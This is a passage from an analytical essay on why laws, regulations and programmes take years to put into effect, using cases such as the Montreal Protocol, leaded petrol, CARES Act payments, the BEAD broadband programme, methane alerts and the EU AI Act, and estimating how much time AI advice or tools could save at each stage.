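Some of the delay is a matter of choice. Congress or a court set time limits for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. The deadlines do not explain the whole difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. OSHA finished a standard on ergonomics within a year of proposing it by assigning nearly 50 full-time staff instead of the usual five, but other standards had to wait. Congress annulled the ergonomics rule a few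 months later.

In the EU, bargaining causes the longest delays. National governments blocked a directive on women's representation on company boards for ten years. A reform of social security coordination has fared worse, with national governments rejecting provisional deals reached in March 2019 and December 2021. A perfect draft on the first day would probably not have helped, because the governments disagreed about what the law should do.

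The same institutions can move very fast when they agree. On 3 May 2023 the Commission proposed a law to speed up ammunition production for Ukraine, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 20 July. Urgent files took about a fourteenth as long as other files. But the urgent laws were mostly narrow, often temporary and widely supported, and members of the Parliament still worried that they had lost the chance to scrutinise them properly.

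### The Montreal Protocol

The treaty that protects the ozone layer is the best-known case of governments carrying out scientific advice in time. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. When they published the hypothesis, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

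The United States and a few other countries restricted CFCs in spray cans in the late 1970s, but then progress slowed. Chemists kept revising their estimates of the eventual damage, and producers pointed to the uncertainty. Formal treaty talks began in January 1982. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported an ozone hole that the models had not predicted, with springtime ozone above their Antarctic station down by more than a third.

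Governments started negotiating binding cuts in December 1986 and signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended production at the start of 1996, apart from limited exemptions. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer recovers slowly. In 2022 the treaty's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica, despite illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s.

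Suppose a perfect adviser had been available in 1974 and governments had trusted it. It could have confirmed the hypothesis, predicted the ozone hole and written the text of the protocol. This would have saved at most the 13 years to 1987, and only if every government had signed immediately. If the talks on cuts had still taken nine months, as they did in 1986–87, it would have saved about 12 years. If governments had still needed the time they took between the first formal talks in 1982 and the signing in 1987, it would have saved about seven and a half years.

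Companies spent most of the next eight years or so testing substitutes for toxicity, building factories to make them and redesigning equipment. A good adviser might have suggested better substitutes, but companies would still have had to build the factories. If the talks had taken nine months and the phase-out had still taken about eight years, rich countries would have stopped producing CFCs around mid-1983. The atmosphere would have started to recover sooner, but recovery would still have taken decades.

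Governments signed the Montreal Protocol about six months before an international panel of scientists firmly linked CFCs to the ozone loss. This was one answer to what Bengio and colleagues, writing about AI policy, call the evidence dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is conclusive. The protocol began with a moderate cut, required regular scientific reviews, and let its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty.

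Several things made agreement easier. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in most spray cans cheaply, and chemical companies had already identified possible substitutes for refrigeration. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Once DuPont backed international limits in 1986, it had good reason to want them to bind its competitors too. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, which made staying out costly. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for their conversion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

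An adviser could have recommended the trade restrictions and the fund in 1974. But it was also lucky that the industry had so few companies that needed to change, and no adviser could have arranged that.

### Leaded petrol

Countries took almost a century to get rid of leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stops engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers who made the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning. Alice Hamilton of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale, both experts on industrial poisons, warned that exhaust fumes could harm the wider public. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and a committee then studied a few hundred drivers and garage workers for some months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban but asked for more research, which the government did not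 fund.

The industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people carried far more lead than natural sources could explain. The Environmental Protection Agency issued limits on lead in petrol in 1973. Makers of the additive sued, and an appeals court upheld the limits in 1976. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. More than 100 countries still sold it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme began a campaign against it. Algeria was the last to stop, in 2021.

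The United States limited lead in gasoline in 1973, 48 years after the Surgeon General's conference and 48 years before Algeria stopped selling leaded gasoline. In the first period, the main obstacle was disagreement about how much harm exhaust lead was doing. Most officials did not know, and the companies that sold the lead funded most of the research. A trusted adviser could have settled the question in 1925 and saved up to 48 years, at least in the United States.

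After 1973, the difficulty was increasingly in acting on the evidence about lead. Refineries needed new equipment to make unleaded petrol of the same quality, and drivers feared it would damage their older engines. Some people also made money from the delay. Innospec, which made the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts in 2010 to offences that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Another correct report on the dangers of lead would have done little to stop bribed officials in Iraq from buying the additive.

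The division isn't exact. Commercial interests helped keep the science in dispute before 1973, and some governments probably knew little about lead for years afterwards. An industry that can pay to cast doubt on scientists can do the same to an AI. But action can follow quickly once someone deals with what is blocking it. Governments in sub-Saharan Africa agreed in 2001 to phase out leaded petrol, and with help on refining and imports, the region had done so by 2006.

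The ozone treaty had advantages that the campaign against leaded petrol lacked. Many refineries had to change, and for decades no treaty funded conversion in poorer countries or restricted trade with countries that kept using lead. Lead also does most of its harm close to the road, so each government could put off the decision without much pressure from its neighbours.

### AI in drafting and consultation

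Several governments now use AI to prepare laws and rules. The United Arab Emirates has perhaps the most ambitious plans. In September 2026 its cabinet approved an AI adviser with 32 specialised assistants, which will analyse policies and legislation and follow up on decisions (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, 2026). A separate system for lawmaking is still in development. The cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said in November that it is meant to speed up the legislative cycle by as much as 70% (Al Bayan, *مريم الحمادي*, 2026). The system will link laws to court rulings and public opinion, look for gaps and propose drafts for specialists to review. The government hopes to release it next year.

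The 70% is a target, and nobody has measured a saving yet. If it means cutting the total time by 70%, Amdahl's law implies that at least 70% of the calendar time must currently be spent on work the system can take over. This is more plausible in the Emirates than in Brussels. The country's rulers and cabinet make its federal laws, and its national assembly is mainly advisory, so bargaining probably takes a smaller share of the time.

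The US Transportation Department plans to write regulations with Google's Gemini, ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members. Drafting a rule can take people months, but the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* adds that the department has already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. At a demonstration in December 2025, Gemini produced a proposed rule within minutes, but its output often lacked text that the law requires, according to AutoConnectedCar's summary of ProPublica's reporting, *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026).

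A missing passage is probably easy to fix, and later models should make fewer such errors. It matters more that drafting is only part of the work of making a rule. Suppose a transport rule takes 46 months, half as long as an OSHA rule, and six of those months go to drafting. An instant, flawless draft would cut the total to 40 months, a saving of 13%. The six months is an assumption, but even if drafting took a year, almost three years of other work would remain.

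AI could also lengthen the court stage. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. For now, opponents have trouble bringing such a case. The legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not say which rules they wrote with AI, and readers may not be able to tell. An agency that keeps its use of AI secret may protect a rule for a while, but it risks losing the rule years later, after people have started to comply.

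US agencies are also developing tools to sort public comments from consultations, and the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents to repeal them, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

The British government built a tool called Consult, which groups consultation responses by theme. In 2025 the Scottish government tried it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials who checked its work sorted some answers differently, but the British government said this had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. In a later test, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

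The British government expects Consult to save 75,000 staff days a year across about 500 consultations, or 150 days for each. A team of five would take six weeks to do that work, so the tool might bring a decision forward by about that long. This would shorten one stage, but the public still needs time to respond, and ministers still have to decide what to do about the objections. AI also makes objections easier to write. A company or campaign group can now send an agency hundreds of pages of detailed technical comments, and American agencies must respond to the significant points or risk losing in court.

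The largest time savings at an agency like OSHA would have to come from the 54 months before it proposes a rule. AI can already read the scientific literature and model costs industry by industry, which might shorten that period considerably. But it can't make an employer let inspectors into a factory, and a new head of the agency may still decide that some other hazard comes first.

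## Paying for a programme and staffing it

After a legislature passes a law, officials still need money, staff and a way to reach the people the law is supposed to help. The money starts with an appropriation, the legislature's permission to spend a given sum. In the United States, this often requires a separate bill from the one that creates the programme, so an agency can have a duty but no budget for it. Someone then has to decide how to divide the money among places and people. The agency hires staff, sets up a data system to record who is eligible and who has received what, and buys equipment and services, usually through a competition among suppliers. Many national programmes also reach the public through states or contractors, each of which may have to do its own hiring and buying and set up its own data system.

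The time these steps take varies widely. In 2020 the US government began paying people 14 days after Congress ordered it to. More than four and a half years after Congress funded a broadband programme in 2021, the programme had connected only a few hundred homes.

### Two kinds of payment under one law

The CARES Act became law on 27 March 2020, two weeks after the president declared Covid a national emergency. It ordered one-off payments of up to $1,200 per adult and several kinds of extra unemployment benefit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, sent the one-off payments itself. GAO's *Stimulus Checks* gives the dates for that round and two later ones. The states paid the unemployment benefits, and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the average time they took to pay their first claimant.

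| Payment | Sent by | Days from law to first payment |
|---|---|---|
| First one-off payment | IRS | 14 |
| Second one-off payment (December 2020 law) | IRS | 2 |
| Third one-off payment (March 2021 law) | IRS | 6 |
| Extra $600 a week for people on unemployment benefit | States | 25 |
| Benefits for the self-employed and others not normally covered | States | 38 |
| Up to 13 more weeks for people whose benefits had run out | States | 50 |

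The IRS already had most of what it needed. It knew the incomes and addresses of everyone who had filed a recent tax return, had bank details for many of them, and had sent out stimulus money in 2001 and 2008. According to The Independent's *More than one million dead Americans were sent $1.4 billion*, it worked from 2018 and 2019 returns and reused its 2008 procedure. That saved time, but the old procedure lacked a check against death records that was added later, and the IRS sent $1.4 billion, about half of one per cent of the money, to more than a million dead people. Tax Notes' *Chief Counsel Advice Enabled Stimulus for the Dead, GAO Says* (2020) adds that a fault in an online tool left 445,000 people without the extra money for their children.

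GAO put improper payments (money sent to the wrong person or in the wrong amount) at around 2%. The larger failure was probably that some eligible people never got a payment. Many people on very low incomes do not have to file tax returns, so the IRS had no record to work from. In May 2021 the Treasury's tax inspector identified perhaps 10 million people who might be eligible.

The states were just as willing to pay. Within two days, 53 of the 59 states (the Act counts territories as states) had signed up for all three unemployment programmes. But each state runs its own unemployment system under its own laws, and new claims rose to ten times their usual level within three weeks. The quickest state took three days to pay just the first person under a programme, and the slowest took 111. The inspector general looked closely at 12 states, and none could show that it had paid 87% of newly eligible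 claimants within 21 days, the normal standard for regular benefits.

Staffing was one cause. The 12 states had an average of 816 people working on unemployment claims before the Act, and by the end of July they had 1,539 employees and 1,444 contract workers. But the new staff had to learn the rules, which kept changing. States had to build the programme for self-employed people while the Labor Department was still working out who was eligible. State officials said later guidance reinterpreted points they had thought were settled.

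Officials in a third of the states that answered said their computers were not good enough for the new programmes. Congress chose a flat $600 a week partly because many states could not have programmed their old systems to base a supplement on each worker's wages. States that had finished modernising were on average only eight days faster at paying newly eligible people, and 15 days faster at starting the extra weeks of benefit, than states still planning to modernise. They were no faster at paying the $600 supplement. Some of the time saved may be due to better management, since well-run states may have modernised first. An AI that had rewritten every state's software overnight might have saved one or two of the five to seven weeks.

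Haste also cost money. Twenty of 50 states skipped at least one of the required checks against records of wages, new hires and immigration status. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion from all unemployment programmes between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. The Labor Department thinks the estimate is probably too high. States reported recovering $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, about 1% of the estimated fraud.

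The comparison does not prove that federal agencies are better than states at sending money. The IRS needed to know who people were and what they earned, while the states also had to establish that someone had lost work, which no employer could confirm for the self-employed. Unemployment insurance had an improper payment rate of more than 10% even before Covid. The IRS also took longer when it had to do something new. The March 2021 law also created monthly payments to parents, which began in July. Congress had set that start date, giving the IRS four months to prepare.

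### Five years of broadband plans

In November 2021 Congress provided $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), to bring fast internet to homes and businesses that lack it, mostly in rural areas. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme through 56 states and territories. Morris (2025), a former deputy head of NTIA, described its 14 steps to Congress:

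1. NTIA publishes the rules for applying.
2. States say that they want to take part.
3. States request planning grants of up to $5 million.
4. NTIA reviews and awards the planning grants.
5. States submit five-year action plans.
6. The Federal Communications Commission publishes maps of existing service, which states can challenge.
7. NTIA uses the maps to divide the money among the states.
8. States submit initial proposals.
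9. NTIA reviews the initial proposals.
10. States publish their own maps and hear challenges to them.
11. NTIA reviews the results of the challenges.
12. States hold a competition among internet companies.
13. States submit final proposals.
14. NTIA reviews the final proposals.

Even then, no money is released until a second federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has signed off (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026). States then have six months to finalise contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *States Working on Finalizing BEAD Contracts, Beginning NEPA Reviews* (2026), and environmental reviews follow.

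| Year | Main progress | Homes connected |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Congress provides the money | None |
| 2022 | NTIA publishes the rules | None |
| 2023 | NTIA tells each state how much it can have | None |
| 2024 | NTIA reviews initial proposals | None |
| 2025 | NTIA changes the rules and states hold new competitions | None by August |
| 2026 | NTIA approves the last final proposals and construction begins | A few hundred by about mid-year |

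The Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* confirms that no construction project had received any money by August 2025. In June 2026 NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told Congress that only Nebraska and Louisiana had connected anyone, according to Fierce Network's *NTIA chief says 2 states have deployed BEAD dollars*. Both had used fixed wireless, a radio link to the home. Bode's blog post *It's The Corruption, Stupid* puts the number of homes at a few hundred. Bode is a journalist who is very hostile to the 2025 changes, so this figure is only a rough guide.

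Each party blames the other for the delays. In 2024 Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the responsible House committee, complained of red tape that NTIA had added to the law. She noted in *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Hearing to Assess BEAD Program Implementation* that 16 initial proposals were still waiting for approval nearly 14 months after states learned their share of the money. Democrats blame the Trump administration, which in June 2025 dropped the preference for fibre-optic cable and made every state cancel its provisional awards and start again. Michigan had already worked through 392 applications by then. Matsui (2026), in *Ranking Member Matsui Full Opening Remarks for CAT NTIA Oversight Hearing*, accused the administration of 18 months of delay.

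The dates partly support both complaints. More than three and a half years had passed before the restart. NTIA's *Assistant Secretary Arielle Roth Announces 50 BEAD Final Proposals Approved* (2026) reports that the agency then took eight months to approve 50 of the 56 plans, and estimates that the new rules saved $21 billion. Part of that saving comes from giving people cheaper technology, including satellite service, which will serve 22% of the locations in the approved plans.

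The stages also have defenders. Blair Levin, a telecoms analyst, said in Inside Towers' *BEAD Process Delays Probed During House Hearing* that much of the delay came from the need for new maps, because Congress wanted to avoid the waste and fraud of an earlier programme, the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund. About a third of the companies that won money from that fund eventually defaulted, according to Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next*. Illinois cut its satellite locations by more than half after new federal maps showed that many already had service or were in the wrong category.

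Some stages protected private interests as well. The journalist Ezra Klein made the 14 steps famous as an example of Democrats tying up their own programme. Bharat Ramamurti, a former Biden adviser, replied that Senate Republicans had insisted on the cautious design. In the account given in Washington Monthly's *The Broadband Story Abundance Liberals Like Ezra Klein Got Wrong* (2025), he said they wanted to guard against waste, but were also acting for large internet companies that wanted more chances to shape the programme. Klein later published a clarification, according to Stelzig, in *Explaining BEAD, Broadband Abundance?*

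The defence seems right about the maps but less convincing about the rest. Paying a company to connect a house that already has broadband is a waste, and checking takes time. It is harder to see how a five-year action plan prevents fraud. It is also too early to tell whether the caution has reduced defaults. Roth said in June that defaults had affected about 1% of locations, but most companies had not started building, and a company that bid too low finds that out during construction.

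NTIA approved the last BEAD plan, from Illinois, on 25 August 2026. The 56 plans cover 3.79 million locations and $18.19 billion of construction (Neenan, 2026, *With all BEAD Plans Approved*). That leaves more than $21 billion without an agreed use. Michigan signed its first contracts the next day, giving companies four years to finish most of the work, and Hawaii was already building. In September, about a million eligible locations were still outside the plans, according to researchers (cited in Neenan, 2026, *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*). In November, the Commerce Department sent states lists of locations for another round of grants, which will take nine months (Neenan, 2026, *States Receive BEAD Cleanup Round Locations*). If the winners of that round also get four years, some homes will wait until 2031, almost ten years after Congress provided the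 money.

AI could have shortened parts of this. It could compare maps with satellite images and company records, read 392 applications in an afternoon, and find errors in a state's plan before NTIA does. According to Fierce Network (2026), California submitted its final proposal in December 2025 and corrected it several times before NTIA approved it in July 2026, with about a fifth fewer locations. A better first draft might have saved several of those months. But states will spend about three months of the new round hearing and settling challenges, partly to give small towns and companies time to respond. AI would not have prevented the restart either. The programme was more than three years old when a new president took office with different views on fibre. A programme that outlasts the government that began it needs the next government's support too, and correct advice to the first government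 does not guarantee that support.

### Hiring people and buying AI

An agency can save time with AI only if it has the AI and staff who know how to use it. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, a Forethought paper, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies. Her evidence dates mostly from 2023 and 2024. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. Civilian agencies were catching up in one respect, as they disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023.

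The federal government has recently taken about 100 days on average to fill a job, against its own target of 80, and it pays technical staff much less than AI companies do. Purchasing adds delay because an online product usually needs FedRAMP, a federal security approval that can be slow and expensive to get. In early 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, reportedly wanted its programmers to use Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, but it chose a different product because Cursor's maker was not planning to seek the approval.

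Price is less of a problem. In August 2025 the same agency arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency for a year. But having a licence doesn't necessarily make work faster. When the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. Today's AI agents can do far more than those assistants could, so these results probably understate what governments could gain now.

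Old systems also limit the gains. Vaintrob points to data that agencies keep in incompatible forms or have never digitised. *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of federal retirement records, many of which are kept on paper underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. AI could extract the data from scanned files in moments, but someone still has to fetch the paper. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) similarly concludes from earlier research that results depend more on routines, data and clear responsibility than on the quality of the model.

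AI can get around some of these obstacles. Lewis suggests that an AI assistant could help disaster victims apply to several agencies at once with the same information, even before those agencies replace their computers. AI agents can also do much of the programming needed to replace old software. Agencies would still have to test the new system on real cases before they stopped using the old one, and an official who takes the risk of switching gets little credit if the new system works. Vaintrob counts such incentives among the main causes of delay.

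Her proposals include letting one agency rely on another's security approval, writing standard contract terms for AI, raising technical salaries and speeding up hiring. She also wants governments to prepare for a crisis that forces agencies to rush in AI they have barely tested. Experts outside government could form standby teams and build tools that agencies could use at short notice.

Critics of the paper worry that a government that depends on AI companies will be reluctant to regulate them. Vaintrob accepts that suppliers could gain influence this way, but thinks a government without its own experts would be even easier to influence. Another criticism is that the paper gives little evidence that gradual adoption is safer than quick adoption. The unemployment programmes provide some evidence, because states under pressure to pay quickly skipped required checks, and an agency installing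 AI in an emergency might do the same.

A more practical objection to building tools outside government is that the government still has to adopt them. Suppose a charity had owned a flawless program for processing unemployment claims in March 2020. Each state would have had to sign a contract, check the program's security, give it access to wage and identity records, and connect it to the system that issues payments. Staff would have needed training to handle appeals, and some official would have had to answer for mistakes. A governor could have waived competitive bidding, but someone would still have had to connect the program to a decades-old database, and the few people who understood that database were already busy with the surge in claims. Outside experts would also have needed access to the systems and help from those same people.

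This objection reduces the value of outside tools but doesn't eliminate it. If a tool takes a year to build and six months to adopt, building it beforehand saves two-thirds of the time. The remaining six months can also shrink if the builders get security approval early and a few agencies use the tool in ordinary times. The IRS probably needed only two days for its second round of payments, instead of 14, because its staff had sent out the first round that spring.

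## Enforcing the rules

Some people will ignore a law if they can. To make them comply, a government needs a standard precise enough to test against, a way to detect violations, an authority with the staff and legal power to act, and a penalty that changes behaviour. If one of these is missing, the others achieve little.

Suppose a company saves €1 million by leaving a gas leak unrepaired, and the fine for doing so is €5 million. If the regulator detects 90% of such leaks but acts on only 10% of those it detects, the expected fine is €450,000, and a company that considers only money will leave the leak unrepaired. Perfect detection would raise the expected fine only to €500,000. If the regulator instead acted on 30% of the leaks it detects, the expected fine would be €1.35 million, and repairing the leak would be cheaper. But if the standard were so vague that courts threw out half of the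 cases, the expected fine would fall to €675,000, and the company would again save money by not repairing the leak.

### Methane leaks

Methane causes about a third of today's global warming, but it stays in the air for only about a decade, so stopping leaks helps quickly. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) finds large leaks with its Methane Alert and Response System, which it piloted in 2023 and has run fully since 2024. Some satellites scan wide areas for high concentrations of methane, and others take sharper images that can pick out a single facility. An AI program searches the images for plumes, and at least two experts check each one it flags. Analysts then work out who probably runs the site and email the government, usually within a week of when the satellite detected the plume.

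UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) reports that AI lets analysts process 12 to 15 times more data, and that it picked out 80% to 85% of the confirmed methane plumes before an expert looked at them.

Governments and companies have been much slower to respond. The table draws on UNEP's *Invisible but not unseen* (2024) and *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025), and on a UNEP press release (2026). The share for 2025 comes from UN News (2025).

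| Reported in | Alerts sent since the start | Share answered |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 1,200 | About 1% |
| October 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% |

UNEP counts an alert as answered only if someone sends back information about the plume. Recipients acknowledged 43% of the alerts in the first nine months of 2024, according to the energy news service Argus Media, so many of them read the emails but did nothing more that UNEP could see.

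Part of the rise from 1% to 12% may come from a change in counting. The 2024 figure is a share of alerts, but the 2025 figure is a share of leaking sites over 12 months, according to a note in the magazine New Energy World. UNEP has sent between three and four alerts per site on average, so the answers it received in 2024 could have covered about 4% of sites. Most of the increase is therefore probably real.

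Governments seem to respond to far more alerts when they have named someone to receive them. According to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, guidance that the International Energy Agency wrote with UNEP's help, 24 countries had done so by early 2026. Those countries respond to alerts for nearly a third of their sites, and Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen respond for almost all of theirs. Fourteen countries have received alerts without naming anyone, and they respond for 2% of their sites. Their alerts are emailed to the diplomat who represents the country at UNEP, who may not know whom to call.

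Inaction may well be an oversight in some of the 14 countries, one that a government could correct in an afternoon, although Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, said in June that "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice." Governments that already want to stop leaks are more likely to name a contact, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much naming one helps. A low response rate also doesn't always mean that a state is weak. The United States has a large environmental agency, but its response rate is 2%, according to *Big Oil’s big methane is still a big problem*, by the campaign group Earthworks.

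Replying to an alert also doesn't mean fixing the leak. By November 2026 UNEP had confirmed fixes at 46 sites in 13 countries, five of them since June, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). That is no more than about 3% of the more than 1,500 sites UNEP has sent alerts about. Some of the fixes were large. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades and had the same near-term effect on the climate as half a million cars.

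UNEP's own team partly defends the low number. In *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System*, Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026) report that most of the plumes they received explanations for came from short events the operator had permission for, such as planned maintenance or an emergency release. Other plumes need repairs that take months or years. This is plausible, but the team had explanations for only about 170 sites, and companies are probably more willing to reply when they have a permit to show. If most of the plumes are legal, better detection will mainly find more methane that nobody is required to stop releasing.

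Few governments have promised anything that an inspector could check. The Global Methane Pledge, which 159 countries have signed, is not binding and sets a global target without assigning cuts to any country, according to Health Policy Watch's *World falls far short of methane cut targets halfway to 2030 deadline*. The IEA suggests that governments deal with the largest recurrent leaks within 30 days of an alert and with lesser ones within 60 or 90. It also advises them to give officials the legal power to make operators reply, hand over information and carry out repairs, because officials without that power can only forward the alert and ask operators to act.

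Some governments are giving up enforcement powers they already have. In October 2026, President Trump announced the end of his predecessor's methane rules, and US regulators were about to drop penalties for the largest emitters (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026, *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug*). The EU was preparing to delay its own methane rules. US and European officials argue that the rules threaten the price and supply of energy. A later government that wants the rules back may have to spend years rewriting them before it can fine anyone.

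UNEP wants governments to answer 80% of alerts by 2030, and ten countries already do. The IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* reports fewer very large leaks in Algeria and Argentina, but no fall in the world total.

### Illegal CFC-11

Breaches of the ban on CFC-11 took years to detect, but enforcement was then quick. CFC-11, once used to make insulating foam, is one of the ozone-destroying gases that the Montreal Protocol banned, and developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, to about 67,000, although countries were reporting almost no production. The measurements suggested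 that the increase came from eastern Asia.

That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitute. In May 2019 another group of scientists traced much of the increase more precisely. They took measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that sample the air many times a day, then ran weather models backwards to see where the polluted air had come from. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could locate the source of the rest, because much of the world has no station close enough.

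China's environment ministry inspected more than a thousand companies in the summer of 2018, before the second study came out, and shut down illegal producers. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sent the head of a foam company to prison for ten months. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen by about 10,000 tonnes a year, to about 5,000. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000, roughly where they had been before the increase.

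The inspections may not fully explain the fall in CFC-11 emissions. Emissions of two related chemicals from the same region started falling a year or two earlier, so some producers may have stopped before anyone published anything about the emissions. The foam they had already sold will leak CFC-11 for decades.

Still, action came far more quickly than it has for most methane leaks, even though the scientists could name only a region and UNEP can often name the facility. The biggest difference was probably that the permitted level of new CFC-11 production was practically zero, so no company could claim to have a permit. China also had a matching domestic law and a ministry that could enter factories and close them. Most of the emissions that scientists could trace came from China alone, which had accepted money from the protocol's fund to end production and would have had to explain itself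 to the other members every year. Foam makers also had a legal substitute they could buy immediately.

A better detector would have helped more here than it has with methane, because illegal production had probably gone on for about five years before the first report. Emissions returned to their earlier level about a year after that report.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages over several years. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, began in February 2025. Duties on developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Much of the Act concerns "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help decide who receives public benefits. Their makers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate level of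 accuracy". These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

The Act relies on technical standards to define what is appropriate. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025, but none was ready by the end of that year. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, the company has the same duties but must guess how a regulator will test its product.

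The 27 EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. Most missed the deadline, and many had still not finished in early 2026. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the high-risk rules, whichever is higher for large companies, but those countries had nobody to impose them.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, and the European Parliament and the national governments agreed to a postponement in May 2026. As of December 2026, the duties are due to begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 16 months later than planned. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Act's bans still apply, as do its duties for developers of general-purpose models,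 whom the Commission has been able to fine since August 2026. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so job applicants will have waited more than six and a half years for its protection.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Supporters of postponement argued that companies would otherwise spend money complying with guesses about the standards, then spend more once the standards arrived. Small companies would suffer most, since they can't afford many lawyers. Countries with working authorities would also have enforced the Act while others ignored it.

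Civil rights groups replied that the delay leaves people without protection from systems that employers and banks are already using. The delay also penalises companies that prepared on time. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 may therefore escape rules that would have covered it under the old date. Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in early 2026, so few other laws offer that protection.

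The argument about standards is good, because a duty that nobody can test mostly produces paperwork. The argument about authorities is much weaker. A government doesn't need a technical standard to choose a regulator and start hiring, and postponement took the pressure off governments that had not done so. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once the standards were ready, with a final deadline as a backstop. The fixed dates that replaced this plan are an improvement, because slow drafting of the standards can no longer delay the rules.

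A precise standard can also measure the wrong thing. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) write in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that fewer than 5% of covered employers have published one, and that those that did reported acceptable results. The audit compares broad averages, so a tool can pass and still treat a particular group badly at one stage of hiring.

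### What AI can do for inspectors

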